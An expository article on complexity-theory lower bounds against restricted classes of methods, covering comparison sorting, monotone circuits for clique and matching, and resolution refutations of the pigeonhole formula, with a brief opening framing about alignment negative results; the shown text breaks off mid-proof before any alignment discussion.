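# Lower Bounds Against Restricted Classes of Methods, and What They Show About Alignment Techniques

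## What a lower bound against a class of methods says

In computational complexity theory, a lower bound is a proof that solving a problem takes at least a certain amount of some resource, such as time, memory or logic gates. Most of the strong lower bounds proved so far apply only to a restricted class of methods. They show that methods in that class can't solve the problem with less, but they don't directly show anything about methods outside it. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, has similar negative results. Some concern ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and others concern inferring people's values from their behavior. Readers of such a result have to work out whether it rules out one technique or every solution to the problem, a question complexity theorists have faced about their own theorems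 for decades.

### Problems, algorithms and cost

In this theory, a problem is a question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "put this list in order". An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that gives the right answer on every input. Theorists state the number of steps it takes as a function of n, the size of the input, and usually take the worst input of each size. A polynomial number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, while an exponential number grows like 2ⁿ. When n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need about forty trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

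The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (Sipser, 1992, *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*). One problem in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most theorists expect they do.

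A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, wired without loops, that turns n input bits into an output bit. Each gate computes a simple function of one or two bits, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the size of the circuit is its number of gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length, which can be designed independently. Sipser recounts a theorem of Savage that every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so circuits are at least as powerful as ordinary programs. Proving that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits would therefore show that P and NP differ.

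An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query but not inspect. Some theoretical work on AI debate models the human judge as an oracle.

### Three kinds of hardness statement

Three sorts of theorem go by the name of hardness result, and in casual summary they sound alike.

| Kind | Form | What a cheaper method would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Class-relative lower bound | Every method in class C needs cost s(n) | The method lies outside C |
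| General lower bound | Every method needs cost s(n) | The proof of the bound contains an error |
| Conditional hardness | If assumption H is true, every method needs cost s(n) | H is false |

The class-relative statement is that for every method in C and every large enough n, there is an input of size n on which the method either uses at least s(n) resources or answers wrongly. The general statement, which drops the words "in C", implies the class-relative statement for every class, but the class-relative statement for a restricted class does not imply the general one.

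In all three, the method is fixed before the bad input is chosen, so different methods may fail on different inputs. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) turns this into the task of finding an input on which a given circuit errs, when the circuit is too small to compute the function. The lower bound guarantees that such an input exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. It also doesn't show how well the method does on typical inputs, since one failure per input size is enough to make the theorem true.

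A researcher who has a lower bound against C can stop looking for an efficient method inside C. If an efficient method exists, it uses something that C excludes, which is a useful hint about where to look. A general bound would justify giving up on efficient exact solutions and settling for approximations or special cases.

A conditional hardness result gives reason to think a problem is hard only if its assumption is true, and one of the most widely used assumptions is now in doubt. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published what it presents as a disproof. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*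 reports that Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, has confirmed a slightly weaker version that would still refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. If the disproof stands, theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" will still be true but will no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard. Results that assume only P ≠ NP would be unaffected, because the new algorithm is still slower than polynomial.

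### Sorting ten items

A comparison method sorts ten items of different weights using a balance that compares two at a time. It may choose each weighing based on earlier results, but it learns about the items only from these comparisons. How many weighings does it need in the worst case?

The items can start in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the method has to rearrange each of these differently. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 21 comparisons can produce at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 different sequences of outcomes. That is fewer than the number of orders, so at least two orders must produce the same sequence. The method then rearranges both in the same way and gets at least one wrong. Every comparison method therefore needs at least 22 comparisons on some input. The argument doesn't rule out 22, because 2²² = 4,194,304 is more than the number of orders, but like any lower bound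 it doesn't show that 22 are enough. The bound is log₂(10!), about 21.8, rounded up. For n items the same argument gives log₂(n!), which grows roughly as n log₂ n.

Now suppose that the items are exam marks, each a whole number from 0 to 9:

3, 7, 3, 0, 9, 1, 7, 7, 2, 5

Counting sort sets up ten boxes labelled 0 to 9 and goes through the list once, adding one to the box whose label matches each mark. The boxes end up holding 1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 1. Going from left to right and writing each label as many times as its box was counted gives the sorted list 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 9. The procedure never compares one mark with another. The theorem's lower bound of 22 comparisons is still true, because it applies only to comparison methods and counting sort is not one.

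Small marks do not make the problem easier for comparison methods. The ten marks could be the digits 0 to 9 in any of their 3,628,800 orders, so a comparison method still needs 22 comparisons on some such list. The saving comes from using a mark directly as the address of a box, an operation that the class excludes and that is practical because the range of marks is small. People often shorten the theorem to "sorting takes n log n steps", which leaves out the restriction to comparisons and is false for lists like this one.

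### Why theorists prove bounds against restricted classes

Sipser says lower bounds are hard to prove because the class of algorithms is so rich. A proof has to rule out every possible trick, including those nobody has thought of. He divides the restricted alternatives into natural models, which allow only operations suited to the problem, such as sorting models, and handicapped models, which start from a general model and weaken it until a proof becomes possible. Arora and Barak (2009), in the textbook chapter *Circuit lower bounds*, describe a similar shift. Researchers hoped to settle P versus NP by studying circuits, made almost no progress on general circuits, and turned to restricted ones, where they proved good bounds.

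Surprisingly little has been proved about general circuits, given how common hard functions are. Shannon showed in 1949, by counting, that most functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are more functions than small circuits to compute them. His argument does not identify a specific hard function. The open problem is to prove a large lower bound for an explicit function, which here means one in NP. The problem is easier for much larger classes. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, obtain the full 2ⁿ/n bound, but for a class that allows exponential running time and a powerful oracle.

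The main tool for proving lower bounds for explicit functions is gate elimination. For example, parity is the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit computes parity without XOR gates, which compute the parity of two bits. Fixing one input to a constant makes some gates redundant, and the remaining circuit computes parity, or its negation, on n − 1 inputs. Schnorr showed that a suitable choice always removes at least three gates, so repeating the step gives a lower bound of 3(n − 1) gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) rewrites his proof as a procedure that finds the inputs on which a smaller circuit fails. If XOR gates are allowed, a chain of n − 1 of them computes parity, so even this modest bound depends on which gates are allowed.

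The same dependence explains why published records seem to conflict. Arora and Barak gave the best bound in 2009 as about 5n, which holds for circuits without XOR gates. When circuits can use every two-input gate, the record was only 3.1n even in 2021, set by *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021). *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by Mishra and Santhanam that gives a bound of 4n, less a term of order log n, for a function in P and the same full set of gates. An earlier version of that report claimed 3.5n. For 3-SAT in a standard binary form, Yianni and Allahyar prove only about 2.43n, up from the elementary n − 1. Most theorists believe that 3-SAT needs circuits larger than any polynomial.

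These figures may already be out of date. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a preprint on how much computation matrix multiplication takes. One intermediate step is a bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all entries of a list differ. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a, in general circuits, which would be the first to grow faster than n. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it in the text. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) quotes Zamir, who suggested that the chance of someone eventually resolving P versus NP had perhaps risen from one per cent to five. As of early December no independent specialist had confirmed the step, and the preprint's Lean check covers part of the matrix result and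 does not fully verify this bound. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* notes that OpenAI withdrew three papers in October over a sign error, which is some reason to wait for confirmation. Even if the bound is right, it falls far short of the superpolynomial growth that would separate P from NP.

Stronger lower bounds are known for restricted classes of circuits. Theorists have had exponential bounds for circuits with a fixed number of layers since the 1980s, and Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, are still improving the exponent. Some restricted bounds are exact up to a constant factor. For example, the orthogonal vectors problem takes two lists of n vectors, each d bits long, and asks whether some vector in the first list has no 1 in the same position as a 1 in some vector in the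 second. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) proves that any formula for this problem, meaning a circuit that may use each intermediate result only once, has size at least of order n²d. The obvious formula, which tries every pair, has that size. For general circuits, which may reuse intermediate results, no established technique gives a lower bound greater than a small multiple of the input length.

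### Five checks

The sorting theorem is simple enough to show what a reader should ask of any class-relative bound.

1. Which restriction does the proof use? It may differ from the one in the theorem's title. The argument about 22 weighings never used the fact that a weighing compares two items, only that it has two outcomes. The same proof therefore covers every method that learns about the list through yes-or-no questions, including questions about a single binary digit of one mark. Counting sort gets past it because looking up a box is a step with ten outcomes.

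2. Which methods does the class cover, and do people use them? Quicksort, merge sort and insertion sort are all comparison methods, so the bound applies to much everyday sorting.

3. What lies outside the class? For sorting, the answer includes counting sort, which works well for exam marks and is no help to someone who has only a balance.

4. Which resources does the theorem count or hold fixed, and which does it leave free? The sorting bound counts comparisons and ignores memory. Counting sort spends memory instead: for keys of 64 bits it would need 2⁶⁴ boxes, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In OpenAI's matrix preprint, the bound counts multiplications and divisions and would hold even if additions cost nothing.

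5. Is the bound evidence that the problem itself is hard? That depends on how close the class comes to the best methods there are, which the proof seldom settles. Monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no negation, need superpolynomial size for the NP-complete clique problem and also for matching, which Edmonds showed how to solve in polynomial time.

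## Monotone circuits: finding the restriction the proof depends on

A yes-or-no function of n bits is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. "At least two of these bits are 1" is monotone. Parity is not, since a second 1 turns its output back to 0. Monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, can compute every monotone function and no others, although a circuit may need about 2ⁿ gates. Allowing NOT gates may make the circuit for a monotone function much smaller.

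### Cliques and perfect matchings

A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge links two vertices. A circuit receives a graph on n vertices as n(n − 1)/2 bits, one for each pair of vertices, and a bit is 1 if its pair has an edge. For example, a graph on six vertices, A to F, could have seven edges. AB, AC and BC form one triangle, DE, DF and EF form another, and CD links the two. The circuit receives this graph as fifteen bits, seven of which are 1.

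A clique is a set of vertices that all have edges to one another. This graph has cliques of three vertices and none of four. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once, such as AB, CD and EF. Without CD the graph would have no perfect matching, because each triangle has three vertices and one would stay unpaired. Adding edges never destroys a clique or a perfect matching, so "has a clique of k vertices" and "has a perfect matching" are both monotone functions. Clique is NP-complete, and matching is in P.

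The obvious monotone circuit for clique checks every set of k vertices and ORs the results, which takes exponentially many gates when k grows like a power of n. Razborov (1985), in *Lower bounds on the monotone complexity of some Boolean functions*, showed that no monotone circuit of polynomial size can compute the same function. Berg and Ulfberg (1999) put his bound at n^Ω(log n), where Ω(log n) means at least a constant times log n. Andreev soon proved an exponential bound for a different function. Alon and Boppana (1987), in *The monotone circuit complexity of Boolean functions*, sharpened both results and gave the first exponential bound for clique. Their bound is n^Ω(√k) for k between 3 and n^(1/4), as stated in Jukna's textbook chapter *Monotone Circuits*. When k is fixed, the lower bound is within logarithmic factors of nᵏ, according to Rossman (2010), in *The monotone complexity of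 k-clique on random graphs*, so monotone circuits can hardly improve on checking every set.

### The method of approximations

The lecture notes *Exponential Circuit Complexity for NP-Complete Problems* work through the proof for k = n^(1/4). Suppose some monotone circuit computes the clique function. Working from the inputs to the output, the proof gives each gate an approximator, a much simpler function that agrees with the gate on almost all of a chosen set of test graphs. Each gate adds errors on only a tiny share of the test graphs, but the output gate's approximator must be wrong on a large share of them, so the circuit must have many gates.

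There are two kinds of test graph. A positive one has a single clique of k vertices and no other edges, and the circuit has to accept it. A negative one comes from colouring each vertex with one of k − 1 colours and linking every two vertices whose colours differ. Any k vertices include two of the same colour, which are not linked, so the graph has no clique of k vertices and the circuit has to reject it. On the six vertices above, with k = 3, the triangle ABC alone is a positive graph. Colouring A, B and C red and D, E and F blue gives a negative graph with nine edges and no triangle.

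An approximator is a list of vertex sets, and it accepts a graph if at least one set on the list is a clique. The proof allows at most M sets on a list, each with at most ℓ = n^(1/8) vertices, so a list can detect only cliques much smaller than k. The input bit for the edge AB gets the list containing just {A, B}, which accepts exactly the graphs that contain that edge.

For an OR gate, the proof merges the lists of the two gates that feed it. For an AND gate, it takes the union of each set from the first list with each set from the second. This works on a positive graph because the graph has only one clique, and if that clique contains both sets, it also contains their union. On a negative graph, if the union is a clique, then so are both sets, so the unions cause no new wrong acceptances. The proof then deletes every union with more than ℓ vertices. Either operation can leave more than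 M sets on the list, in which case the proof uses the sunflower lemma to shorten it.

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair shares the same elements. The shared elements are the core, and the sets are the petals. If we treat each edge of the six-vertex graph as a set of two vertices, then {A, C}, {B, C} and {C, D} form a sunflower with core {C}. Erdős and Rado proved in 1960 that any collection of more than (p − 1)^ℓ · ℓ! sets, each with at most ℓ elements, contains a sunflower with p petals. To see why, we first pick sets from the collection, no two of which share an element, until no more can be added.

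- If this gives p sets, they are a sunflower with an empty core.
- If not, the sets picked contain at most (p − 1)ℓ elements between them, and every set in the collection contains at least one of those elements. Some element therefore lies in at least a 1/((p − 1)ℓ) share of the sets. Remove it from those sets, repeat the argument on them with ℓ − 1 in place of ℓ, and add the element to the core at the end.

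The proof sets M = (p − 1)^ℓ · ℓ!, with p = n^(1/8) log n. Any list with more than M sets then contains a sunflower with p petals, and the proof replaces all p petals with their core, a step called plucking. Every subset of a clique is a clique, so plucking never makes the list reject a positive graph that it accepted before. It can make the list accept a negative graph, but only if the core's vertices all have different colours while every petal contains a repeated colour.

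That is unlikely under a random colouring. Two given vertices get the same colour with probability 1/(k − 1), and a petal has at most ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 pairs of vertices. Since ℓ² = k, a petal contains a repeated colour with probability at most 1/2. The petals share no vertices outside the core, so the probability that all p petals contain a repeated colour while the core does not is at most 2^(−p). A gate needs fewer than M² pluckings, so it adds wrong acceptances on at most a fraction M² · 2^(−p) of the negative graphs.

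Deleting large unions causes the opposite error, the wrong rejection of positive graphs. A deletion can affect a positive graph only if the graph's clique contains the deleted set, and a set with more than ℓ vertices lies inside at most a fraction (k/(n − ℓ))^ℓ of the possible cliques. Each gate makes at most M² deletions, so it adds wrong rejections on at most a fraction M²(k/(n − ℓ))^ℓ of the positive graphs.

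At the output gate, the list is either empty or not. An empty list rejects every graph and is wrong on all the positive ones. A list with at least one set X accepts every negative graph in which the vertices of X have different colours, which is at least half of them. Dividing these totals by the error per gate gives a lower bound on the number of gates:

- for an empty list, at least ((n − ℓ)/k)^ℓ / M², which exceeds n^(n^(1/8)/12) for large n;
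- for a non-empty list, at least 2^(p−1) / M², which is about n^(n^(1/8)/3) or more.

In both cases the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial, and in fact exponentially in a power of n.

### Where negation breaks the proof

The lecture notes *Monotone Circuits for Clique Must be Large* point out that De Morgan's laws turn any circuit into one that negates only input bits. For example, "not (a and b)" becomes "(not a) or (not b)". This at most doubles the number of gates. The steps for AND and OR gates then work as before, but the proof fails at the inputs because a negated input bit has no good approximator.

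The negated bit "A and B have no edge" is true for almost every positive graph, since a random small clique rarely contains both A and B. It is true for only a 1/(k − 1) share of the negative graphs, those in which A and B have the same colour. An empty list is wrong on almost all the positive graphs, and any other list accepts at least half of the negative graphs, which is far too many. A single negated input can therefore introduce as much error as all the gates together had to introduce in the final count, so the lower bound shrinks to one or two gates.

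Better approximators would not make the argument work for circuits with negation, because a small circuit of that kind can tell these test graphs apart by counting edges. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, a positive graph has 45 edges and a typical negative graph has about 44 million. A circuit that accepts graphs with at most 45 edges classifies nearly all of them correctly with a polynomial number of gates. It is not monotone, since adding edges can change its answer from yes to no. In general, the method requires accepted inputs with few 1s and rejected inputs with many, which *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) describes as the "opposite of what they should be" for a monotone function. The proof therefore depends on the absence of negation, and it would fail for any class in which small circuits can check that an input has at most a given number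 of 1s.

The superpolynomial lower bound for clique still holds for circuits with up to (1/6) log log n NOT gates, a result of Amano and Maruoka cited in *Testing k-Monotonicity* (2016). Any circuit can be rewritten to use only about log n NOT gates, adding only polynomially many other gates. Extending the technique to log n NOT gates would therefore separate P from NP, as *Depth Lower Bounds against Circuits with Sparse Orientation* (2014) notes.

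### The same method applied to easy problems

Razborov's theorem about clique would have proved that P and NP differ if every monotone function in P had monotone circuits of polynomial size, but Razborov showed in 1985 that some do not. He applied the same method to perfect matching in bipartite graphs, where the vertices form two groups of n and edges run only between the groups, and proved that monotone circuits for this problem need n^Ω(log n) gates. Ordinary circuits of polynomial size solve it. His bound for matching is correct but is not evidence that matching is hard in general, which raises the question of how much the clique bound shows about clique.

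Tardos (1988), in *The gap between monotone and nonmonotone circuit complexity is exponential*, widened the known gap to exponential by reusing the clique proof. That proof uses only the fact that the clique function accepts the positive test graphs and rejects the negative ones, so the same bound holds for every monotone function that does this. Tardos constructed an easily computed one from the Lovász theta function. Applied to a graph's complement, in which edges and non-edges are swapped, the theta function gives a number between the size of the original graph's largest clique and the fewest colours needed to give adjacent vertices different colours. This number is at least k on positive graphs and at most k − 1 on negative ones, and it can be closely approximated in polynomial time. Rounding the approximation might make the function non-monotone, so Tardos added a small term that grows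 with the number of edges. The result is a monotone function in P that needs exponentially large monotone circuits.

Her function is much less natural than matching, for which Razborov's bound remained the best known for forty years. As late as November 2024, de Rezende, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler–Leman*, asked whether matching might have monotone circuits of size n^O(log n). The smallest known had size 2^O(n). Cavalar, Göös and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching*, ruled out circuits of size n^O(log n) by proving a lower bound of 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))), where n is the number of vertices on each side and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In terms of the n² input bits, the exponent is 1/6.

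Each of their positive test graphs consists of a single perfect matching. To build a negative one, they randomly colour the vertices with two colours, each used an odd number of times, and join every pair of vertices on opposite sides that share a colour. In *The Story of Sunflowers*, Rao (2025) sketches a version for graphs that need not be bipartite. There, a negative graph consists of two separate cliques, each with an odd number of vertices, such as the two triangles without the edge CD. The approximators are now lists of small matchings.

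The sunflower step is harder for matchings than for cliques because a petal succeeds only if both ends of each of its edges have the same colour, which has probability about 2^(−ℓ) for ℓ edges. Razborov needed enough petals to offset this low probability, which raised the limit on the length of a list to roughly 4^(ℓ²) times smaller factors. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues reduced the limit to (cℓ log²(ℓ/ε))^ℓ, where c is a constant and ε is the allowed error. They used robust sunflowers, whose petals may overlap outside the core as long as at least one of them succeeds with high probability.

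Existing lemmas about robust sunflowers apply to sets of vertices, but different matchings can have the same vertices. The proof therefore divides the vertices at random into ℓ blocks and keeps only the matchings whose edges each lie in a different block. No two of the remaining matchings have the same vertices, and enough remain for the lemma to apply. A matching with ℓ edges lies in a random perfect matching with probability at most (e/n)^ℓ. So unless r is of order n, most positive graphs contain no matching from a list with at most r^ℓ matchings of each size ℓ. A circuit with 2^w gates leads to r of order w³ log² n, so w must be at least about n^(1/3).

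Progress on sunflowers strengthened the bound, but a lemma Rossman published in 2014 would already have given an exponential bound with a smaller exponent. *On set-like sunflower-free families of subspaces over finite fields* (2026) reports that, in the original setting, the best known upper bound on a collection of sets of size ℓ with no p-petal sunflower is (Cp log ℓ)^ℓ sets, for a constant C. Erdős and Rado conjectured that the logarithm is unnecessary. Bucić, He and Lee settled a related conjecture about subsets of an n-element set in *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (2026), but it is not known to imply Erdős and Rado's.

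### Functions in smaller classes

The matching proof also covers functions that are easier than matching. A graph has an odd factor if some selection of its edges gives every vertex an odd number of selected edges. This happens exactly when every connected part of the graph has an even number of vertices. The six-vertex graph has an odd factor, but removing the edge CD leaves it without one. An algorithm can check whether a graph has an odd factor using memory that grows only like log n. The odd-factor function gives the same answer as the matching function on all the test graphs in the matching proof, so the same exponential lower bound holds for it.

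Cavalar, Göös and colleagues go further by padding, which means adding input bits that have no effect on the answer. Any function computable in logarithmic memory has constant-depth circuits (circuits with a fixed number of layers) of size 2^(n^δ), for any fixed δ > 0. After enough padding, that size is polynomial in the length of the padded input, while the monotone lower bound remains superpolynomial. For every fixed k, this gives a monotone function that has constant-depth circuits of polynomial size but needs monotone circuits of size n^Ω((log n)^k).

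Grigni and Sipser asked in the early 1990s whether any such function exists. Cavalar and Oliveira (2023), in *Constant-Depth Circuits vs. Monotone Circuits*, came close, with a function whose constant-depth circuits also needed parity gates. They also proved that if no such function existed, there would be a new lower bound for general circuits, because some functions with polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² would have none of depth log n. The 2025 theorem showed that such a function does exist, so the lower bound cannot be proved this way.

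The main gaps between general and monotone circuits are as follows, where Ω(1) stands for a positive constant.

| Monotone function | What is enough when negation is allowed | Monotone size is at least | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite perfect matching | Polynomial time | n^Ω(log n) | 1985 |
| Tardos's function | Polynomial time | 2^(n^Ω(1)) | 1988 |
| Inconsistency of linear equations modulo 2 | Polynomial size, depth (log n)² | 2^(n^Ω(1)) | 2019 |
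| Bipartite perfect matching | Polynomial time | 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))) | 2025 |
| Odd factor | Logarithmic memory | 2^(n^Ω(1)) | 2025 |
| Padded odd factor | Polynomial size, constant depth | n^Ω((log n)^k), any fixed k | 2025 |

The third row, a result by Göös, Kamath, Robere and Sokolov, shows what negation can contribute. The function accepts a set of equations if no assignment satisfies all of them, and an unsatisfiable set stays unsatisfiable when more equations are included. Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly by summing equations so that variables cancel, but AND and OR gates alone have no comparable way to cancel terms.

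### Algorithms that avoid subtraction

Some algorithms in practical use have the same restriction as monotone circuits. Pure dynamic programming solves a large problem by combining answers to smaller ones, using only operations such as addition and multiplication, or minimum and addition. Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2026) note in *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* that many such algorithms are monotone arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply non-negative numbers but never subtract. Avoiding subtraction makes an algorithm less sensitive to rounding errors. Monotone lower bounds are useful in practice to someone choosing between these algorithms and others.

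Subtraction is even more powerful in arithmetic circuits than negation is in Boolean ones. Valiant showed in 1980 that a single subtraction can reduce the number of gates exponentially. The 2025 paper *Negations are powerful even in small depth* gives the largest possible gap, with a polynomial in n variables that has a three-layer circuit of size O(n³) but needs monotone circuits of size 2^Ω(n). It also describes a problem that a greedy algorithm solves exactly by always taking the best next item, but that pure dynamic programming needs exponential size even to approximate.

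Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues construct a polynomial that has small ordinary circuits, but monotone circuits need exponential size to compute any power of it. Computing a power with a monotone circuit and then taking the root with a standard routine therefore doesn't help in general, even though it adds a non-monotone step at the end. The proof turns each arithmetic circuit into a Boolean one that records only whether the value is above zero, and taking powers never changes that.

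### Slice functions

Negation reduces circuit size very little for some monotone functions, such as slice functions. A slice function with cut-off m outputs 0 on every input with fewer than m ones and 1 on every input with more than m ones, so only inputs with exactly m ones need any real computation. Berkowitz proved in 1982 that the monotone and general circuit sizes of a slice function differ by at most a polynomial. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2023) gives an explicit conversion from a general circuit of size s to a monotone circuit of size 2s plus a polynomial in n.

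The conversion first moves all negations to the inputs, which accounts for the factor of two. On an input with exactly m ones, the other bits contain m ones if a given bit is 0 and m − 1 if it is 1. The monotone test "at least m of the other bits are 1" can therefore replace the negated bit. For example, take m = 2 and the input 1, 0, 1, 0. The second bit is 0 and the other bits contain two ones, so its test outputs 1. The first bit is 1 and the other bits contain only a single one, so its test outputs 0. Small monotone circuits can compute all these tests. Two more tests of the same kind then force the output to 0 on inputs with fewer than m ones and to 1 on inputs with more than m.

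This makes slice functions a possible route from monotone bounds to general ones. The m-edge slice of the clique function rejects graphs with fewer than m edges, accepts those with more, and agrees with the clique function on graphs with exactly m. A circuit can decide clique for any graph by counting the edges and using the matching slice, so if clique is hard for general circuits, some of its slices are hard too. A superpolynomial monotone lower bound for such slices would imply a superpolynomial bound for general circuits and prove that P and NP differ.

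Razborov's test graphs can't be used to prove a lower bound for a slice function. They pair sparse graphs that the function must accept with dense graphs that it must reject, but a slice function never accepts a graph while rejecting one with more edges. The only informative test graphs for a slice function have exactly m edges, so a proof would have to separate graphs that can't be distinguished by counting edges.

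## Resolution proofs: checking whether real programs fall in the class

Unlike monotone circuits, SAT solvers are in everyday use by engineers, and lower bounds for a proof system called resolution apply to most of them. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or reports that no such values exist. To verify software, for example, an engineer can encode "this code has a bug" as a formula and run a solver to check that nothing satisfies it. When a solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run contains a proof of that fact. Buss notes in *Tutorial on Proof Systems Connected to SAT Solving* that for most solvers this is a resolution proof. Some unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, so these solvers need exponential time on them.

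### Clauses and refutations

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. A clause consists of literals joined by OR (∨), so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. Solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses that must all be true at once.

Resolution has one rule. From A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, where A and B stand for any further literals, it derives A ∨ B. If x is false, A must be true for the first clause to hold, and if x is true, B must be true for the second to hold. A refutation is a series of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. Rao (2011), in *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound*, gives an example that starts from five clauses:

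x ∨ y ∨ z,  z ∨ ¬y,  z ∨ ¬x,  w ∨ ¬z,  ¬w ∨ ¬z

Four steps refute them:

1. x ∨ y ∨ z and z ∨ ¬y give x ∨ z.
2. x ∨ z and z ∨ ¬x give z.
3. w ∨ ¬z and ¬w ∨ ¬z give ¬z.
4. z and ¬z give the empty clause.

Every unsatisfiable list of clauses has a refutation. Lower bounds concern the length of the shortest one, counted in clauses.

### The pigeonhole formula

The pigeonhole principle is the fact that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. The pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that they can, so it is unsatisfiable. For four pigeons and three holes (A, B and C), it has twelve variables. The variable A1 is true if pigeon 1 is in hole A, and the others follow the same pattern.

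| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every pigeon is in some hole | A1 ∨ B1 ∨ C1, A2 ∨ B2 ∨ C2, A3 ∨ B3 ∨ C3, A4 ∨ B4 ∨ C4 |
| No two pigeons share hole A | ¬A1 ∨ ¬A2, ¬A1 ∨ ¬A3, ¬A1 ∨ ¬A4, ¬A2 ∨ ¬A3, ¬A2 ∨ ¬A4, ¬A3 ∨ ¬A4 |
| No two pigeons share hole B | ¬B1 ∨ ¬B2, ¬B1 ∨ ¬B3, ¬B1 ∨ ¬B4, ¬B2 ∨ ¬B3, ¬B2 ∨ ¬B4, ¬B3 ∨ ¬B4 |
| No two pigeons share hole C | ¬C1 ∨ ¬C2, ¬C1 ∨ ¬C3, ¬C1 ∨ ¬C4, ¬C2 ∨ ¬C3, ¬C2 ∨ ¬C4, ¬C3 ∨ ¬C4 |

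That makes 4 pigeon clauses and 18 hole clauses, 22 in all. With n holes, the number of clauses grows only as n³, but Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation has length at least 2^Ω(n). Raz points out in *P≠NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* that the obvious refutation has length 2ⁿ times a polynomial, so resolution can do little better. Adding pigeons makes the claim more plainly false, but Raz reports that the length is still at least of order 2^(n^(1/3)), however many pigeons there are.

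### Why every refutation is long

*Simplified and improved resolution lower bounds* (Beame and Pitassi, 1996) gives a much shorter proof than Haken's, and Rao's lecture notes give a version with simple numbers. The proof shows that fixing some variables would remove all the long clauses from a short refutation, and then that every refutation must contain long clauses.

Suppose there are m pigeons and m − 1 holes. We consider only arrangements in which every hole contains exactly one pigeon and one pigeon is left over. In these arrangements, "pigeon 1 is not in hole A" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole A". With four pigeons, we can therefore replace ¬A1 with A2 ∨ A3 ∨ A4, much as the conversion for slice functions replaces a negated bit. After these replacements, no clause contains a negation.

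We call a clause wide if it has at least m²/18 variables. The formula has fewer than m² variables, so at least one of them, say A1, appears in at least 1/18 of the wide clauses. We put pigeon 1 in hole A, which makes A1 true and every other variable for that pigeon or that hole false. All clauses that contain A1 are now true and drop out. The remaining clauses form a refutation of the formula with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. Repeating this m/2 times leaves half the pigeons and at most a fraction (17/18)^(m/2) of the wide clauses. If the refutation began with fewer than (18/17)^(m/2) wide clauses, none are left.

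But any refutation for k pigeons contains a clause with at least 2k²/9 variables, which is m²/18 when k = m/2. To find this clause, we give each clause a weight, the smallest number of pigeon clauses that together imply it in the arrangements considered. A pigeon clause has weight 1. The empty clause has weight k, because if we drop any one pigeon's clause, the arrangement that leaves out that pigeon satisfies all the others. A derived clause weighs at most the sum of the weights of the two clauses it came from. If we trace back from the empty clause, always to the heavier of the two, the weight falls by at most half at each step, so it can't skip the range from k/3 to 2k/3.

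With four pigeons, a clause in that range has weight 2. One example is A1 ∨ B1 ∨ A2 ∨ B2, which follows from the clauses for pigeons 1 and 2 because they can't both be in hole C. It is false when pigeon 1 is left over and pigeons 2, 3 and 4 are in holes C, A and B. If we take pigeon 3 out of hole A and put pigeon 1 there, pigeons 1 and 2 both have holes, so the clause must be true. The only variable that has become true is A1, so any clause that follows from these two pigeon clauses and is false in the first arrangement must contain A1. Giving pigeon 1 pigeon 4's hole instead shows that it must also contain B1, and the same argument for pigeon 2 gives two more variables.

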